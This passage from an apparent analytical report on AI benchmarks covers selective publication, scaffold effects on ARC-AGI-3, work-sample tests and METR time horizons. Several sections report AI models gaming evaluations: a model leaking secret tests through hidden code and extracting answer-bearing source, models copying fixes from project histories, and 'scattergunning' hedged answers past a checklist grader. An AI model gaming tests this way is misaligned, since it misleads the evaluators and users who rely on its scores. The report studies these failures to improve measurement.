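A company can also mislead people by choosing which results to publish. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a high rating is valuable publicity. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an April 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that some developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish the rating of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

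Choosing the best of many results raises a rating even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 27 such ratings will be about 20 points too high on average. In the Arena's system, a model with a 20-point lead should win about 53% of votes against its rival. This small lead can move a model up several places when many have similar ratings. Votes cast after the release gradually correct this error. If the versions do differ, choosing the best one is also a sensible way to develop a product.

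Singh and colleagues also found that companies had unequal access to the site's data. They estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received about 30%. A company with more of this data can learn more about which questions visitors ask and which answers they prefer. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the study and said that any developer could submit more models for testing.

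Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had come second on the Arena, but it had tested an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later entered the ranking at about 32nd. The experimental version's rating may have accurately reflected what voters liked, but it did not apply to the model people could download.

Companies can also choose the testing conditions. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it reported two scores on FrontierMath, one of 25% and one of 10% or lower. It announced a similar pair of scores for the smaller o3-mini, and Epoch AI's test of that model gave 11%. A commenter with access to Epoch AI's results, writing in the forum discussion *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, did not know how OpenAI had obtained the higher figures but suggested extra computing, tools or a vote among several answers. Both scores can be correct, but a forecaster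 who compares one company's higher figure with another's lower one will see a gap that may not exist.

### Exploiting the scorer

Some models get high scores by cheating. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. By METR's definition, a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, the model's early submission contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

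The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success treats breaking the test as evidence that the model can do the work, which is clearly wrong in many cases. Finding an exploit takes skill, but it may take far less than the task was meant to require. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

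The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four doublings. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that an estimate of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. At 270 hours, it could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was probably not far beyond its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. That is a reasonable judgement about one model, but because it relies partly on the trend, it isn't fresh evidence for the trend.

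METR also believes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Comparisons between models therefore depend partly on how well each test discourages cheating and how carefully the testers look for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Such copying could explain part of the 80.3% record even if no answers leaked into the training data.

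### Sound questions that measure the wrong thing

A test can be free of leaks, errors and cheating and still not measure the ability it claims to measure. *Measuring What Matters*, a 2025 review by Andrew Bean and colleagues, looked at how common this problem is. Twenty-nine experts examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They found, as noted earlier, that only 53% came with evidence of construct validity.

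About half of the benchmarks did not clearly define the ability they were meant to measure. If two tests define "reasoning" differently, a model can improve on one and not the other without either test being wrong. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, so many published leads may be due to chance. Bean and colleagues also warn about tasks that accidentally require a second skill. For example, if the answer to a logic puzzle must follow a complicated format, a model that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong looks worse at logic than it is.

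The review counted each benchmark once, however often people rely on it, and a few popular tests account for most of the public argument about AI progress. A benchmark may also be valid even if no one has published evidence that it is. Still, the findings weaken any claim that a higher average across many benchmarks must mean more general intelligence.

### How much of the measured progress is false?

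If leaked answers explained most of the progress, scores on new and private questions would have stayed low. They have not.

The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after Mythos's training data cut-off. *Section 6* gives Mythos 97.6% on it, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 95.2%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 42.3%. Three AI models graded the proofs. Two of them were Anthropic's, but Gemini agreed with the grades on 58 of 60 solutions. Mythos also scored highest of the four and Opus 4.6 lowest on GPQA Diamond, which has been public since 2023.

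Private tests have produced similar rankings to public ones. Models that did well on GSM8K generally did well on GSM1k too, and correcting FrontierMath, whose main problem set is private, barely changed the order of the models. Akhtar and colleagues also found no clear difference in saturation between public and private tests, though they included only four private ones. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems, which is a reason for caution about OpenAI's own scores. But Anthropic has no such access, and its Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on Tier 4 in June 2026.

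A Google DeepMind employee wrote on an AI forum that the company takes leaks seriously and has several safeguards against them, but still optimises its models for known benchmarks. This seems plausible for a careful developer, and it means that a score can overstate general ability even without leaks, as Goodhart's law would predict, because engineers have focused on the skills that well-known benchmarks test. New questions of the same type would not reveal the problem, since the model has become better at answering them.

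The distortion varies widely between tests. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the best score rose from about 5% at launch in July 2025 to 88% when the corrected set came out in June 2026. If errors affected 38% of the original problems, the launch score would have been about 8% on the error-free ones, so the correction explains around three points of an 83-point rise. The errors distorted the timing more, because part of the progress didn't appear in the scores until June 2026, when it seemed to happen all at once.

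OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro implies that about four or five points of the 57-point rise are above the highest score a model could earn honestly. That is the minimum inflation the figures imply, since models may also have copied or remembered answers to sound tasks, and nobody has published a good estimate of how often they did. But even if a quarter of the passes in the 80.3% score were false, the score would still have risen from 23% to 60% in eight months.

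The gaps between leading models shrink much more once leaks, errors and cheating are taken into account. Most of Mythos's lead over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified is above the highest score a model should be able to reach honestly, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rank on METR's tasks depends on how cheating is counted. Leaks and errors therefore don't explain the rise in scores since 2024 well, but they could easily account for a lead of a few points or a few months.

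## One model with different tools and settings

In July 2026, OpenAI changed two settings in the software that its model GPT-5.6 Sol used to play the public games of ARC-AGI-3. The model stayed the same, but its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much of a score comes from the model and how much from the software around it.

Developers call that software a scaffold, or a harness when they use it for testing. It controls what text reaches the model, which tools the model can use and what information carries over from one step to the next. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed.

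### Unhobbling

*From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), uses "unhobbling" to mean removing limits on how much of its ability a model can use. Aschenbrenner counts it as a source of progress alongside larger training runs and better algorithms. He compares a hobbled model to a person who must answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Most people would do badly, and time and paper would help them a great deal without making them any cleverer.

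He lists six kinds of unhobbling:

| Kind | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | Training on people's ratings, so that the model answers a question instead of just continuing the text | Weights |
| Chain of thought | Writing out the steps before the answer | At first only the prompt; in later models, the weights too |
| Scaffolding | One call to the model makes a plan, another carries it out, a third criticises the result | Software |
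| Tools | A web browser or a program that runs code | Software, usually with some training |
| Context length | Reading a whole codebase instead of a few pages | Weights and software |
| Post-training improvements | Later versions of GPT-4 that were better at mathematics | Weights |

Aschenbrenner expected further gains from long-term memory, tool use and more computation when the model runs. *From GPT-4 to AGI* predicts that these changes will turn chatbots into agents resembling "drop-in remote worker replacements".

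Much of the list involves more training, so unhobbling includes more than getting better results from an unchanged model. The essay cites results from METR in which GPT-4 completed 5% of a set of agent tasks as a base model, 20% as first released, and nearly 40% after better post-training, tools and scaffolding. The rise from 20% to nearly 40% involved both new weights and new software, and the figures don't show which mattered more. Forum critics have called Aschenbrenner's claims about unhobbling unrigorous, and this example gives that criticism some support.

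### What each mechanism changes

There are three ways to change a model's **reasoning before answering**. A user can ask for the steps, which changes only the prompt. A developer can train the model to reason at length, which changes its weights. Once the model is trained, a user can also raise or lower its reasoning effort, a setting that changes how much text it writes before answering. Comparing low and high effort is therefore a comparison within one model, unlike comparing o1 with GPT-4.

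A model uses **tools** by writing a text request, such as a line of code, which the scaffold runs before pasting the result into the conversation. Access to a tool depends on software, but the ability to choose when to use it and interpret the result depends on the model's weights. Developers now train models to do both.

**Memory** depends mostly on the scaffold, because a model keeps nothing from one call to the next. At each step the scaffold resends the conversation, or as much of it as fits. When the conversation gets too long, the scaffold can delete the oldest part (truncation) or have the model write a summary and continue from that (which OpenAI calls compaction). It can also keep or delete the private reasoning the model wrote before each action. None of these choices changes the model's weights, but a model may depend on one of them. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning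 kept, so they may do worse when a test deletes it.

**A loop that checks and retries** is software too. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the scaffold can recognise a correct answer, the chance of success within *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If the scaffold can recognize a right answer, a model that is right 20% of the time will succeed 89% of the time when it gets ten independent attempts. If the scaffold can't tell right answers from wrong ones and picks at random, the success rate stays at 20%. Repeated attempts therefore help most with tasks such as programming, where running the code shows whether it works, and much less with tasks such as writing a condolence letter, where no similar test exists.

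Other product changes affect only the interface. If a chatbot company adds a button for attaching a spreadsheet, the model may receive the same text that users could already paste in by hand.

### Separating the model from the scaffold

When a company launches a new model in new software, a single before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Testers need to run both the old and the new model in both the old and the new software.

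Suppose the old model solves 20% of a set of tasks in the old scaffold and 30% in the new one, while the new model solves 40% in the old scaffold and 70% in the new one. The company can truthfully announce a rise from 20% to 70%. The new model alone accounts for 20 of those 50 points, and the new scaffold alone accounts for 10. The other 20 appear only when both change, perhaps because only the new model is good enough to use the new scaffold's tools. Those 20 points can't be divided between the model and the scaffold, because neither would have produced them alone.

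The four results can also show that a scaffold matters less for a better model. For example, a checklist that reminds a model to test its code will do little if the model always does so anyway.

### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games come without instructions, so a player has to remember what it has tried. That makes scores unusually sensitive to the harness.

In July, the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. OpenAI reports that the model could still see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans and guesses behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI's researchers reran the public games with the reasoning kept and with compaction instead of truncation. These changes nearly tripled the score and cut the text the model wrote to a sixth.

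ARC Prize now tests models under two conditions:

- The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, and its only actions are the moves of the game.
- The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the general memory features that its developer built, such as keeping private reasoning between requests and compacting long conversations.

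By default, neither condition lets a model run code or search the web.

ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the fair comparison between models because they all use the same interface. Testers can also read the models' notes, but not their private reasoning. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions by deciding for itself what to write down. The best score on the Standard harness rose from 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September, achieved by GPT-6 Astra.

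With the Provider Adapter, Astra reached 99.9%. ARC Prize ran it at six levels of reasoning effort in both harnesses:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

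The harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning beat Astra with the Standard harness at maximum effort by 34 points. The adapter cost less at every reasoning level. On games Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast with the adapter.

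In the bottom row, turning reasoning off unexpectedly doubled the Standard score compared with low effort. This may be because a model with no private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps. The difference may also be partly due to chance, since ARC Prize uses a single run for each result. The adapter seems to do more than keep private reasoning. If Astra had none to keep with reasoning off, its 61-point gain must have come mostly from a better record of the game.

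### How much was the new model?

Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. The Next Web made this comparison in its launch coverage and later explained the mistake. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol. The other 37 points of the 92-point gap appeared when ARC Prize switched Astra to the Provider Adapter.

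OpenAI's July experiment nearly supplies the missing fourth result:

| Model and games | Minimal harness | OpenAI's memory features | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |

One row comes from public games, which companies can study, and the other from semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish. Scores are also hard to convert from one set to the other. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, but Sol did better on them than on the semi-private ones, where it scored 7.8%. In its report on OpenAI's experiment, The Decoder compared the 38.3% with that 7.8%, which makes the effect of the settings look larger than it was.

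Even with these problems, the table supports two conclusions. The model matters a great deal, because Sol with the memory features still scored far below Astra without them. The features also helped the stronger model at least as much as the weaker one. They might have helped Astra more on a harder test, since its score with them was already close to the maximum.

Later results are harder to compare because ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores by date, gives one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model without labeling the harness. It lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, so anyone who plots the column will repeat the mistake that The Next Web corrected. It also lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% in November. Those figures may well come from the adapter, so forecasters should check before joining them to the Standard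 series.

### Estimates from other tests

Tom Davidson and colleagues made the first systematic estimate of such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They reviewed published techniques of five kinds: tools, prompting methods, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and generating data for further training. To compare gains on different benchmarks, they estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement, which they called the compute-equivalent gain. Most techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase. Techniques that needed extra training typically used less than 1% of the compute of the original training run.

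If developers increase training compute fourfold every year, a fivefold gain equals about 14 months of that growth and a twentyfold gain about 26 months. But Davidson and colleagues relied on results from other researchers, who had chosen tasks on which their techniques worked, and each estimate holds only for its task. The gains cannot simply be multiplied, because two techniques may fix the same weakness. Developers have since trained models to do much of what these techniques added, so the techniques would probably improve current models less.

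ARC-AGI-2 provides a more recent case. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, describes the check-and-retry loop, or "refinement loop", as the defining theme of 2025. ARC Prize (2025) describes a system from the company Poetiq that put such a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The score rose from 31% to 54%, and the cost per task from $0.81 to about $31. The 23-point gain is substantial, but it might not be worth 38 times the price for ordinary work.

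NVIDIA claims a much larger effect on ARC-AGI-3. It says its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, and offers this as proof that system design can unlock performance the model alone does not show. The verified baseline in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) is 30.16% on the semi-private games, whereas press accounts say NVIDIA's 100% came from the 25 public games. The two scores therefore differ in games as well as scaffold, and a developer can tune a system to games it has seen. Running AVO on the semi-private games would be a good test of NVIDIA's claim that it is general-purpose.

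The Decoder's report on the benchmark's launch describes an earlier experiment with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-built harness. The model scored 97.1% on a game the harness suited and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the skill behind the first score came from the people who built the harness.

Scaffolds can also make little difference. Early in 2026, METR tested whether its plain default scaffolds were limiting models' performance by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the coding products made by the models' developers. Neither product gave a significantly longer time horizon than METR's scaffold. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one of the three prize-winning entries in a competition on ARC-AGI-3 got its best score with all its extra machinery turned off. This is weaker evidence, because the entry used a fairly small open model and its author had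 found that results on the public games poorly predicted the competition ranking.

A new scaffold seems to help most when the previous one lacked something the task needed, which would explain why some effects are large and others small. METR's scaffold already lets a model run code and see what it has done, so a commercial product has little to add. ARC Prize's July harness deleted most of the model's thinking, so restoring it made a large difference.

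Gains on one kind of task also don't necessarily appear on another. Astra more than doubled Claude Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 score in the Standard harness. But The Next Web reports that the two tied at 67 on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, where Astra ran in Codex, its developer's own product, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70.

### Engineering or intelligence

In ARC Prize's view, a task-specific scaffold reflects the intelligence of the people who wrote it. A system with general intelligence should not need a new harness for every new task. The Duke result is the best support for this view, which also fits Chollet's definition, under which knowledge supplied in advance does not count as intelligence.

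OpenAI replies that a test always measures a model together with choices about settings, harness and prompts. It recommends the settings it uses in ChatGPT and Codex, since those best match what people use. Supporters add that people think with tools too. An accountant without paper or a spreadsheet would do poor work, but nobody would conclude that they lacked intelligence. The argument is close to decisive under the OpenAI charter's definition, because an employer who wants work done has no reason to take the tools away.

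The comparison with people is less favourable to OpenAI on programming tools. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad and no way to run code, so when Astra could write its own programs in a separate test, ARC Prize read the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. But the human testers did remember what they had been thinking a minute before. OpenAI's complaint seems right that a harness that deletes a model's reasoning after each move imposes a handicap the testers didn't have. The Standard harness lessens this handicap by letting the model keep notes, but a person doesn't have to write down every thought worth keeping.

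The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Chollet objects to harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any developer can use, according to The Decoder. One remaining technical dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. The Next Web instead argues that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while the product on sale is a model. That is true for developers who rent the bare model, but ChatGPT customers buy the assembled system.

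A fair way to judge whether a scaffold's gain counts toward general intelligence is to test the scaffold on tasks its builders had not seen. The Duke harness fails this test, but the memory features in the Provider Adapter pass it reasonably well, since OpenAI built them for its products and they worked on unpublished games.

The line between model and scaffold will be harder to draw when models build their own scaffolds. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) describes an agent that improves its own harness as it plays. On two earlier games, it was about as efficient as an agent with a harness built by hand. Astra also wrote its own maze solver when it could run one. If the model works out which tools a new task requires and makes them, no human engineer can claim the credit, and even Chollet's definition would count that as skill acquisition. ARC Prize wrote in 2025 that "refinement is intelligence",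 which is hard to reconcile with treating every loop around a model as mere engineering. The Decoder also reports that ARC Prize expects good ideas from harnesses to move into the models.

### What this means for forecasts

Usefulness can increase sharply without a new model release. In July, a developer whose product used GPT-5.6 Sol through the older interface could have turned on two settings and got an agent that retained its own plans. Someone judging progress by users' experience might have mistaken this for a more intelligent model, while tracking only model releases would have missed the change. People who used Sol through ChatGPT or Codex would have noticed no difference because those products already had the settings.

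Testing a nearly bare model can also understate what is already possible. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Sol reached a little over a quarter of that score in the official harness and four-fifths of it with the two settings. A forecaster who saw only the official-harness result would have thought the model was much further from ordinary human performance than it was.

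The best scaffolded result may help predict what the next model will do without help. Poetiq's loop reached 54% on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2025, and in early 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% in ARC Prize's test, which uses no loop or tools. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with memory features about a month before Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the Duke harness would have been misleading. But a large gain on hidden tasks at least shows that the weights already contain abilities the usual test doesn't elicit.

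Forecasters would do better to keep two records than to argue over which harness is correct. One would follow successive models in a fixed, simple harness. This record is better for measuring how fast models improve, provided the harness does not handicap some models more than others. The other would follow the best result anyone has achieved on unseen tasks with general-purpose software, along with its cost. It is better for judging what a company could deploy this year. Comparing an earlier score from the first record with a later score from the second, as the line from 7.8% to 99.9% does, makes progress look faster than it was in either.

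## Tests and experiments on samples of real work

A work-sample test uses tasks taken from or modelled on paid work, such as pricing an order or drawing a floor plan. It compares systems under controlled conditions, as other benchmarks do, but a high score is better evidence of practical value because somebody would pay for the tasks. Field experiments give up some of that control to get closer to real use. Researchers randomly choose who may work with AI, then measure what people get done.

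### Three collections of paid tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of jobs. OpenAI picked 44 mostly digital occupations from the largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to combine two field reports into one report on an insurance claim. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

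Other professionals from the same occupation then compare the AI's work with an expert's, without labels. The score is the share of comparisons in which they judge the AI's work to be as good as the expert's or better. The writing itself can still reveal its source, because Claude tended to write in the first person and Grok sometimes called itself Grok.

A system exactly as good as the experts would win as often as it lost and score 50%, or somewhat more if there were ties. The best score in the first results, 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1, was already close to parity. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the top score had reached 74% by February 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%, so graders preferred its work more than twice as often as the expert's.

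*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already finished, most of them for clients on the website Upwork. On average, a project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost $633. One freelancer spent 60 hours on a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another spent 30 hours arranging "Singing in the Rain" for a particular group of instruments. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's files as the commissioned work. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

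*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) comes from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to write tests and training data for AI. Teams of investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers acted out projects for five to ten days, sending emails, building spreadsheets and writing reports. They produced an average of 166 files per project. They then wrote 480 tasks that an agent could do only by searching those files. In a typical short task, the agent must calculate a company's price-earnings ratio from a share price in one document and earnings in another. A language model grades each answer against a checklist of about four items, and the answer fails if any item is missing. The best agent passed 24% of the time.

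| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals, from their own work | Finished freelance projects | Professionals, in simulated projects |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | Under 2 hours |
| Grader | Professionals | Human evaluators | Language model with a checklist |
| First top score | 47.6% (2025) | 2.5% (2025) | 24.0% (January 2026) |
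| Later top score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) | 84.2% (November 2026, revised tasks) |

Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports a newer GDPval score of 88.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 on the public tasks. Mercor ran the test itself and may have scored it differently, so this figure does not continue OpenAI's series. On Mercor's new tasks in the same style, the model scored 75.8%. The score may have dropped because the new tasks are harder, or because developers had tuned their models to the public ones.

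### Grading finished work

Grading is the expensive part of these tests. A single GDPval comparison takes a professional over an hour, so testers would like a model to do it. OpenAI trained one that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes how a similar judge was too lenient on the Remote Labor Index, which the centre runs with the data company Scale AI. The centre had adjusted the judge until it matched human grades of older models, but the judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%.

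In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude 3D model that did not match it. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and AI judges are still poor at operating such software. However, the judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so a forecaster could use it to compare them, but not to estimate how much work they can do.

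Human grades have weaknesses too. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. This is limited evidence that the grades are reliable, because two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time by both failing nearly everything. The early failures were at least easy to recognise. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham recalls a test case in which an agent asked to draw the Superman logo submitted an unrecognisable blob. As agents' work improves, grades will depend more on fine judgements.

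The APEX-Agents checklist also had a weakness, because it gave credit for correct information and ignored wrong information beside it. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) explains that by July 2026 some models had learned to exploit this by giving several answers to a question with one right answer, which it calls "scattergunning". A client would not accept a banker's work if it gave two valuations and left the client to choose. Mercor wrote a new version in which hedged answers score zero. It also halved the number of tasks and added missing details to the files, so that every question had one findable answer.

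The rise from 24% to 84% doesn't reflect progress by the models alone, because Bennett and colleagues say that those repairs made tasks clearer, which raised scores in general. On the new version, the top score rose from 68.6% in September 2026 to 84.2% in November, which is a fairer measure of the gain and still a fast one. Mercor also sells training tasks written by the same network of experts, according to its paper *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*. A model trained on them could improve more on the benchmark than in a real bank.

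### Why GDPval is nearly solved and the Remote Labor Index is not

Brand and Burnham judged GDPval the closest of the three to saturation, and explained that this had not led to automation of the 44 occupations it covers because its tasks are self-contained. Each task includes instructions and the necessary documents, apart from anything the model can find on the web, and ends when the model hands over a file. The tasks leave out the vague requests and missing context of real work, described earlier.

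Brand compares such tasks to fixing a bug or adding a small feature, which AI systems became good at without replacing software engineers. If models saturated GDPval, he and Burnham would expect other office workers to delegate more, as engineers now do, but would not expect their jobs to disappear.

GDPval's tasks are self-contained, which accounts for the gap between high scores on it and AI's effect on the economy. This can't fully explain why scores on the Remote Labor Index are so much lower, because that benchmark's projects are also self-contained, with a complete brief and all the input files. Brand and Burnham point out that this format is more natural for freelance work, which comes with less context anyway.

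The main difference between the two benchmarks seems to be the kind of work they require. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, and the answer is often a Word or Excel file. Remote Labor Index projects mostly involve visual or audio work, partly because the benchmark excludes work that evaluators could not inspect in a web browser. To model a ring, for example, an agent has to operate design software and notice when the prongs look poorly made. Scale AI found that 46% of failed projects were of poor quality, sometimes "child-like", and 36% were incomplete, with videos that stopped early or files missing. The early successes included written reports and data retrieval, along with sound effects, logos and advertisements, so even within this benchmark models did comparatively well at the kind of work common in GDPval.

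The greater length of the freelance projects, which took people four times as long on average, does not seem to explain the difference in results. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success did not fall as human working time rose, and if anything rose slightly. A skilled musician may quickly transcribe a piece of music that every model fails to transcribe, while current models can finish in minutes coding or digital art that would take a person hours.

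The testing setup also held scores down. At first, agents had little of the relevant software and only one hour for projects that had taken people days. By July 2026, they had up to 24 hours, a full desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would. Part of the rise from 4.2% in early 2026 to 15.8% must therefore come from the new setup, but nobody has published results for the older models in it to show how much. In the new setup, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, which suggests that the model mattered a good deal. That comparison is not quite equal, because Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, although Fable 5's tokens also cost more.

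The 15.8% figure amounts to about 38 of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety says none of the three Fable 5 examples it displayed would pass as finished work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon, which earlier sections have used, also rests on work samples. The tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and range from a few seconds of work to more than a day. METR pays skilled people to do them and records how long they take, or estimates the time if it has no successful human attempt. Each model then tries each task several times, and a program usually checks the result. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures, which one can write as

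success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%. Take a model with a horizon of one hour and a *β* of 1. It should succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon describes the difficulty of the work and not how long the model runs, since a model might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

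| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A correction that March lowered recent values by up to a fifth. In the January figures, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated the recent doubling time at about four months. At that rate, a 16-hour horizon would grow to 128 hours, or about three working weeks, in a year.

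METR has too few long tasks to follow the trend much further. The January version of its task set contained 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. It calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate also depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. The choice of tasks affects shorter estimates too. The new task set raised GPT-5's horizon from 137 minutes to 214 with no change to the model. At a doubling time of four months, the difference equals about two and a half months of progress, which is small beside a trend of several years but large enough to reverse the ranking of two rival models.

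The horizon is also much shorter at higher success rates, as the earlier figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed. METR's first report on GPT-5 estimated a horizon of 137 minutes at 50% success, but only 25 minutes at 80%.

METR's human times come from people who were new to the task, as the model is. In one check, contractors took five to eighteen times as long as a software project's maintainers to fix problems in it. Work that takes an outsider an hour might therefore take an insider three to twelve minutes, so a model with a one-hour horizon can't necessarily replace an hour of an experienced employee's time.

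A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. This holds fairly well for METR's programming tasks, but not for the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The trend in horizons may therefore describe little beyond software work. Treating a horizon of "three working weeks" as three weeks of any office job goes well beyond the data.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

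A program can usually score the answers to METR's tasks. In August 2025, METR checked what such scoring misses by giving 18 real tasks from large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was good enough to add to the projects as it stood. Even the passing code lacked adequate tests or documentation, or was badly written. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to bring a passing solution up to standard. That might still save time on a job that takes over an hour, but it is less automation than a 38% pass rate seems to imply.

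*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale. METR asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 pieces of AI-written code without knowing the test results. METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the code that passed the benchmark's tests. Because maintainers can be inconsistent or fussy, METR also had them review human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of those, and the estimate of one half allows for this.

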